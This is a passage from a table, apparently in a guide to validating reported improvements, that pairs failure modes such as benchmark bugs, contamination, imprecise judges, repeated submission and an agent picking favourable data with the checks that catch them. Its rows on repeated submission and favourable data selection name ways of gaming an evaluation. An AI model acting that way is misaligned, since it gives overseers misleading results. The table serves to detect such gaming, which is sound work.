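| Benchmark bug | Misses it | Partly, if a do-nothing method passes | Partly, if the scoring software differs | Compare scored trials with the instructions |
| Contamination | Misses it if both methods use the same model | Partly, with random rewards or an untrained model | Catches it if the data are newer than the model's training data | New test items, and a test for recited items |
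| Imprecise judge | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it if the judge stays the same | Paired comparisons in both orders, more judges, and a minimum detectable gain |
| Wrong explanation | Partly, if it includes A without the new component | Partly, if a simpler cause gives the same gain | Partly, if the explanations predict different results on the new data | Ablations, and a test that separates the explanations |
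| Repeated submission | Misses it | Misses it | Partly, because more data leave less to luck | Count submissions, tighten the threshold and reveal only pass or fail |
| Gain that changes with size | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it only if it includes the full size | Run A and B at full size |
| Unknown rival | Misses it | Partly, if the rival is simple | Misses it | Invite rivals, though no check is complete |
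| Poor question | Misses it | Misses it | Partly, if the agent picked favourable data | Expert judgement, as no reliable automated check is known |
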